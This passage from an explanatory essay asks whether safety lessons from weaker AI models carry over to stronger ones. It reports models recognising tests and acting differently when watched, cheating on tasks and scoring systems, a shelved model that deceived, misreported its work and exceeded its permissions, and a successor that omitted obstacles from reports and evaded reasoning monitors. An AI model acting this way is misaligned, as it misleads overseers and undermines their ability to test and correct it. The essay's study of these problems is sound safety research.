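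The bias is greatest for the deadliest events and disappears for those that leave nearly everyone alive. People can sometimes avoid it by using a record that doesn't depend on their survival, such as the craters on the Moon, which help astronomers estimate how often large objects hit the Earth. The bias probably distorts the nuclear record less than the record of asteroid impacts, because most scenarios of nuclear war leave some survivors. Survival is also still evidence about the risk. People alive in 1945 could have died in a nuclear war, so the decades since then without one are some reason to think that the yearly risk was not extremely high.

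Probably no AI system so far could have killed everyone, so the fact that none has is almost no evidence about a system that could.

### AI systems that recognise tests

The hardest problem in applying lessons from small AI failures to large ones is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

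This measures ability when someone asks the question, not how often models consider the matter unprompted or whether they act on it. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's own report on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned that it was in a test 20 per cent of the time at first and 80 per cent as training proceeded. Chinese models had shown almost no such awareness until recently, but Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that they nearly caught up with American ones within months.

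A model's written answers are a poor guide to whether it has detected a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked in six open models for a pattern of internal activity that distinguished talking to a user from talking to an evaluator. In every model the pattern separated test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance, yet at least 93.9 per cent of the models' answers contained no sign of awareness. The test questions included school mathematics problems, so the pattern may partly reflect an exam-like style. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model's answers mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

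Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse as well as better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models that correctly identified the test's purpose succeeded 61 per cent of the time. Those that mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions succeeded 23 per cent of the time, presumably because they treated the warnings as a trick. The test and the real work were only roughly comparable, but a developer who relied on the test would have misjudged all six models. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) recommends reporting what models think a test is for, because an overall rate of awareness hides differences in behaviour.

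peralice's blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports the more worrying pattern, found in a small experiment that November after a couple of days' work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs of one task, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a test. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. Four days earlier, the blogger had published a post about models that kept cheating even when they were obviously in a test. The result comes from one task and needs repeating, but it shows how a finding about one version of a model can fail to hold for the next.

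Good test results are also harder to interpret when models can recognise a test. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the company Gray Swan tested how often models exploit flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8 per cent of the time and Anthropic's best models 4.1 per cent, against 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such a large difference suggests that some developers have learned how to reduce this kind of cheating, but part of the gap could come from models that behave better because they recognise the test.

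Anthropic tries to measure this by examining a model's internal activity during tests. A critic in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures, in which recognising a test affected a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of the records, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The critic objects that Anthropic did not estimate whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

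More capable models will probably recognise more tests, since OpenAI has found that an environment realistic enough for one generation can look artificial to the next. That weakens any safety claim based on good behaviour in tests, but it does not show that stronger models will be hiding dangerous plans. The difference between watched and unwatched behaviour also doesn't simply grow with model size. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten models followed rules more often when told that someone might be monitoring them. The increase ranged from about 5 to 50 points, and the model with the largest increase was much smaller than one whose increase was less than half as large.

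### Remedies that worked on larger models

The best recent evidence for transfer comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which examines whether AI agents can find ways to train faults out of other models. It covers ten faults, including deception, giving in to users' false beliefs, seeking power and cheating on a task's stated goal.

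For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model of two to seven billion parameters. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip. The agents saw their scores on several tests of the fault and tried again, for up to two days. A monitor rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used the test questions.

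The agents reduced all ten faults. Their leading methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, which is some protection against learning only to pass the visible tests. The gains held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The results did not generalise when agents worked from a single test, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

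This supports Christiano's view that people can learn useful remedies from weak systems. But a factor of 4.7 is modest, since OpenAI's GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. The researchers also retrained each larger model with the method before measuring the result, so they did not test whether a fix made to a small model lasts as that model becomes more capable. A developer could reuse the method on a much stronger system, but would still need a reliable test of whether it had worked.

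They also tried using a weaker model to improve a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is a first step towards the plan in which each generation of AI aligns the next. But the two models were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on a common index, and the audit covered only the faults Sonnet had worked on.

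Chen and colleagues point out that some faults may be so rare or minor in weak models that nobody builds a test for them, yet become dangerous in stronger ones. Without a test, their agents would have nothing to work on. Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about such faults.

The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model for another chance at a higher score. None of these attempts became a reported method. But the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so catching them is weak evidence that people could catch a more capable agent that tried hard to hide its cheating.

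### A model that failed its tests

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misdescribed what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the company did not say which.

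The decision shows that tests before release can find a serious fault, and that a company under heavy competition will sometimes act on the results. OpenAI gave up a product, which is stronger evidence of willingness to act than a promise to stop.

In the same tests, good behaviour in one version did not carry over to the next. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at finishing difficult tasks and less likely to give up early. It was also more likely to carry on without permission and to use outside tools when that was unsafe. Persistence is useful, but it becomes dangerous when a model exceeds its limits, so training for more of it may weaken an earlier remedy. OpenAI said it would look for the cause.

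By November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The company therefore seems to have corrected much of what went wrong in between. But the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

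For much stronger systems, the case is reassuring only about faults that testers can see. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its testers saw it misbehave. The company would have had no reason to shelve a system that hid its faults, as Yudkowsky fears stronger systems may do.

### What would change each side's mind

The case for expecting lessons to carry over would be weaker if a dangerous behaviour appeared in a strong model after researchers had looked for milder forms in earlier models and found none. The Fable result is slight evidence of this kind, though other models had already behaved differently when they thought someone was watching. The case would also be weaker if a remedy that had worked on several generations of models failed after a modest increase in ability, or if models increasingly behaved better in tests than in real use, the reverse of what OpenAI found in its six models.

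Successful forecasts should make people less doubtful that lessons carry over. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecasting model to predict the faults of each new generation from what researchers knew about the one before, and checking its accuracy on past generations. A harder version would skip a generation or two, since a critical try might involve a large jump. Researchers could also suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test and see whether its behaviour changed. In another experiment, one team could secretly train a dangerous goal into a very capable model, and a second team could try to find it. If the second team kept succeeding as the models improved, there would be less reason to fear that a system could hide such a goal.

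Evidence of this kind would build up slowly, because each step from one generation to the next gives only one test of whether lessons carry over, and there are few such steps. Even if forecasters were right about ten generations in a row, and the steps were similar and independent, this would support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent per step. Yudkowsky could also reply that none of the ten systems had been able to take over. To answer him, researchers would need a tested explanation of why the same methods should still work on a system that could take over.
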